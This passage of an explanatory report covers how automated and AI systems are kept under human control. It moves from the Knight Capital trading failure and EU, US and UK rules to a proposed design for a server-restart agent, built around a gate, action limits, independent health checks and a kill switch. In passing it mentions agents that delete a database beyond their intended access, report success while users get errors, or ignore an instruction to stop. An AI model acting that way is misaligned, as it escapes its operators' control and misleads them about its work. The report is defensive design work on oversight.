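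If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed that limit within the first second. Assuming losses stay in proportion to the position, an automatic block at $2 million would have kept the loss to about $140,000. If an alarm had sounded after five seconds and someone had stopped SMARS a minute later, the loss would have been about $11 million. If someone had stopped it after seven minutes, the time Treynor and colleagues allow for detecting a fault and starting to investigate, the loss would have been about $72 million.

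Engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders were still arriving, so those servers also activated Power Peg. The old version was a last-known-good state only while no orders carried the flag. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS, which kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. A halt would have interrupted customers' orders, but continuing to trade cost an average of $10 million a minute.

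### Rules for automated trading

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The controls must be "reasonably designed", but the rule sets no response time.

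Knight's staff had assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, leftover test data had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The settlement was less than 3% of what the failure cost, so the threat of a fine can have given the firm little extra reason to be careful.

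The EU's rules are more specific. The table compares some of the duties in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) with the gaps that the SEC found at Knight, although the EU rules didn't cover Knight.

| EU duty | Gap at Knight in 2012 |
|---|---|
| A designated person reviews each material change before it goes live | Nobody checked the installation |
| After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated person switches it on again | SMARS kept sending orders after it had filled the originals |
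| Monitoring systems raise alerts within five seconds of the event | The monitoring tool had no automatic alerts |
| The firm can cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately | There was no procedure for halting SMARS |
| The firm compares its own records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time where they supply data in real time | One Knight system knew the orders were full, but SMARS didn't |

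The five-second limit covers only the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", which could mean seconds or minutes. A parallel European Union regulation sets the same limit for exchanges and other trading venues. Alerts about possible market manipulation can wait until the next trading day, since they help investigators rather than stop a runaway program.

The power to cancel orders, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", is also limited. It withdraws only orders that nobody has yet accepted, so it would not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades, and it does not stop a program from sending new orders. The European Commission therefore requires arrangements for shutting down the program itself without creating disorderly trading.

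Both the trader in charge and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must monitor the program. Firms must also test their systems once a year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This test might have shown that Knight's monitoring tool fell behind under load. But a runaway program can easily exceed that volume, so a tool that passes the test may still fail when the firm needs it.

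### The AI Act and DORA

The EU's AI Act covers many more industries but is less exact. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed. The operator, which the Act calls the "deployer", is the organisation that uses it.

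| Subject | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | Provider | Design the system so that people can override it, and can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar |
| Human intervention | Operator | Assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Backup plans | Provider | Make the system as resilient as possible to faults, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one option |
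| Monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
| Monitoring | Operator | Monitor the system in use, and suspend it if it may present a risk |
| Incident reporting | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |

These duties leave operators a lot of discretion. The Act doesn't say how quickly a stop button must work, and it allows a provider to achieve resilience without a backup. A long outage that ends without lasting damage may not count as an irreversible disruption. The reporting deadlines help authorities learn from an incident but come too late to limit it.

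The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, reports that the date for AI embedded in products is now 2 August 2028. The postponement gives companies time to see the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027.

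In the same amendment, the European Union clarified that a system used only for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that restarts an online shop's servers is therefore probably not high-risk, while one that does the same for an ambulance dispatch system might be. The Act covers availability mainly where an outage could hurt someone.

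The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes availability a legal duty for financial firms. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), it requires them to manage the risks of their information technology, test its resilience, classify and report incidents, and control their dependence on suppliers. Any AI system that supports a financial service falls under these duties, so a bank's restart agent would be covered even if the AI Act doesn't class it as high-risk.

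UK financial regulators have a similar regime. A firm must identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, the most disruption it can accept. It must show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible circumstances. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, points out that a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime misses an AI system that answers on time but gets steadily worse. In his example, a model that scores loan applications becomes less accurate as the bank moves into a new group of customers, while every availability measure stays normal. He proposes that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a system may become before they treat it as having failed.

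### Advice for industrial plants

Owners of power stations, waterworks and factories can also follow guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, wrote it with agencies from several other countries. Unlike the trading rules or DORA, it is not legally binding.

The agencies recommend setting performance and safety thresholds below which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They want owners to record a known good state so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup. They also recommend limiting AI's direct control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

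Some of the advice would help any operator of an AI agent. The agencies suggest giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from people and other programs. If Amazon had published such logs for the Cost Explorer outage, outsiders could probably tell which commands Kiro had chosen. The agencies also advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

The agencies' advice on human involvement is hard to follow because, as they warn, staff who rely on AI lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about automation in 1983. The agencies propose training, including practice at checking the AI's output against other sensors or what staff can see and hear.

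### A design for an agent that restarts servers

The laws and guidance don't set out a complete design for an AI agent that looks after an online service, but we can assemble one from their requirements and the failures described so far. Suppose a company has 100 identical web servers running at 60% load, and an agent that restarts servers when they get stuck. Each restart takes a server out of use for three minutes. The agent can't reach the servers directly. It sends its requests to a small program, the gate, which checks them against fixed rules and carries out those that pass.

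| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed or availability |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to restart web servers and nothing else | The agent deletes or reconfigures something | Other repairs wait for an engineer |
| Backups that the agent can't delete | Data loss by a route the designers missed | Restoring takes time and loses the newest data |
| Action limits | A wrong diagnosis takes out many servers | Large repairs take longer |
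| Trial on five servers | A repair makes the fault worse | 13 minutes before the wider repair starts |
| Health signal independent of the agent | The agent reports success while users get errors | False alarms interrupt good repairs |
| Automatic reversal | A bad repair stays in place until an engineer wakes up | It may undo a good repair or restore a bad state |
| Kill switch outside the agent's control | The agent keeps acting when it should stop | No repairs by the agent until someone restores its access |
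| Fallback that runs without the agent | The agent or its model provider is down | Slower repairs, and some faults go unnoticed |
| Check of unfinished actions | The agent repeats old actions or leaves servers out of use | A few minutes before the agent resumes |

#### Before the agent acts

Shelby recommends giving AI components narrow, short-lived credentials. Here, the gate could accept a credential that works only for restarts and expires after 15 minutes, so a copy left in a file would soon become useless. The company should also keep its backups under a separate account, at a different provider if possible, even though its agent is meant only to restart servers. An agent can have access that nobody intended, as the PocketOS agent did when it was able to delete a database.

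The action limits are based on the server load. If 25 servers were out of service, the other 75 would run at 80%, which is about the highest load a cautious operator would accept. The gate should count every unavailable server towards the 25, whatever the reason. If 22 have already crashed, the agent may restart those, but it may take only three working servers out of service. A separate cap of five restarts at a time leaves most of the spare capacity for other faults.

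The company also needs a limit on total restarts, because an agent that restarts five servers at a time could keep doing so all day. After 20 restarts in an hour, the gate blocks the agent until a named engineer readmits it, much as the EU rules require a trading program to be switched off. Including the 13-minute trial, the agent can reach this limit in 22 minutes. If all 100 servers need a restart, the other 80 have to wait for the engineer.

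The engineer must be able to lift a limit in an emergency without removing it permanently. EU trading rules let a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for that specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, and after its risk function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The company could similarly let an engineer raise the restart limit for one incident with a colleague's approval, though finding a colleague at night takes time.

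#### While the agent acts

To restart more than five servers, the agent starts with five, and the gate monitors them for ten minutes. The trial takes 13 minutes, including the restart. If restarting breaks half of all servers, the trial has a 97% chance of showing it, but the chance is only 41% if restarting breaks one server in ten. A trial also tests only the conditions that occur during it. Knight had installed its new code in stages over several days, but the orders that activated Power Peg didn't arrive until 1 August.

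The gate can't rely on the agent to judge whether the trial went well. A program on another company's network could load a page and make a test purchase every ten seconds, and the agent could read the results but not change them. To reduce false alarms, the gate might wait for three failed tests in a row. If each test has a 1 in 100 chance of failing by accident, a false alarm would occur about once every four months, and waiting would delay a real alarm by about 20 seconds. This assumes that the tests fail independently, but a fault in the testing company's network could make them all fail, so a second tester elsewhere would be useful.

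If the signal turns bad after a batch of restarts, the gate blocks further restarts and starts the reversal. It can't undo a restart, because the server has already lost what was in its memory. But servers often load newer software or settings when they restart, and the gate can restore the last-known-good versions. Given Knight's experience, it should restore them on one server first and check whether the errors stop. That takes a few extra minutes, during which users of the other affected servers still get errors.

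#### Stopping and starting again

The kill switch makes the gate reject all the agent's requests, so it works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. Engineers should reach it through a login that doesn't depend on the web servers. During Cloudflare's 2025 outage, many customers couldn't log in to change the settings that were blocking their visitors. The gate should let restarts in progress finish, because interrupting them could leave five servers unusable. The on-call engineer should be allowed to use the switch when they only suspect a problem, since the service can run without the agent for a while.

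It can manage because the gate has its own simple rule, which is to restart any server that fails three outside tests in a row, one server at a time. The rule plays the role of the simple controller in the Simplex architecture, although nobody has proved that it will keep the service running. Clearing twenty stuck servers this way takes an hour, while the agent could do it in 22 minutes, including the trial. The rule also misses servers that pass the tests but fail some users. But it needs no language model, so it keeps working when the model's provider has an outage.

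Before the agent returns, the gate compares its log with the actual state of the servers. It logs each restart before it begins and again when it is complete, so an entry with no completion record identifies a restart that may have been interrupted, leaving the server out of service. The gate returns that server to service if it is healthy. It also discards all requests from before the stop because they may be outdated, like the plan that AWS's delayed enactor applied. The EU's requirement to compare trading records with those of exchanges serves a similar purpose.

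Most of the delays affect only large repairs, which are rare but could take down the whole service if they went wrong. Restarting a single stuck server requires no trial and stays well below the limits, so the agent can do it almost as fast as it could without the safeguards.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

The gate's rule can restart a stuck server, but the company needs engineers to find out why servers keep getting stuck. Naming them in a plan is not enough. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People can take over from an AI system only if there are enough of them, they can do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to maintain that ability.

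He sorts AI systems by how important they are to a service and how easily a firm could do without them. Some can be replaced by a substitute, such as another model, and others by a simpler method or manual work. A third group has no workable fallback, and he places important systems in that group in the "danger zone". A system can move into this zone without any change to its software. In one of his examples, an AI assistant answers a bank's customers and a staffed contact centre can take over. The bank is then tempted to cut the contact centre, which shrinks until it can no longer handle the calls. In another, a bank replaces fixed payment-monitoring rules with a learned model and scraps the rules, leaving no fallback.

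Shelby's examples are invented, and he doesn't test his scheme on a real firm, but the incidents at NATS and Waymo support his main point. NATS could enter flight plans manually and Waymo had remote staff, but neither fallback had enough capacity when it was needed.

Keeping idle staff as a fallback is expensive. Suppose a company needed 100 people to answer customers before it had an AI assistant, and needs 20 now. Keeping the other 80 at £30,000 each costs £2.4 million a year. If the assistant is available 99.36% of the time, it is down for about 56 hours a year, so the company pays about £43,000 for each hour of cover. Few companies would lose that much from an hour of unanswered questions. NATS rejected a full manual fallback for a similar reason, and the panel that investigated the NATS failure agreed.

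Shelby acknowledges the temptation to cut staff but doesn't work out when that would be justified. That depends partly on the company's impact tolerance. A company that can accept a few hours without the assistant doesn't need extra staff for a typical one-hour outage, only for the rare long ones. It could keep 20 extra people instead of 80 and have them answer only urgent questions, which would cost about £11,000 per hour of cover. It could also train staff from other departments to help. Each option costs less than a full fallback and is much better than a plan that relies on people who have left.

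Practice costs less than staffing, but it reduces availability. If the company with 100 servers switches its agent off for an hour every month, it runs on the fallback for 12 hours a year. If the fallback fails an extra 1% of requests, the drills are equivalent to a complete outage of about seven minutes a year. That is 1.4% of the downtime that a 99.9% target allows, but 14% of what a 99.99% target allows. A company with the stricter target might hold shorter drills or run them on a few servers at a time. If it skips drills altogether, it won't find out whether its engineers can manage without the agent until there is an outage.
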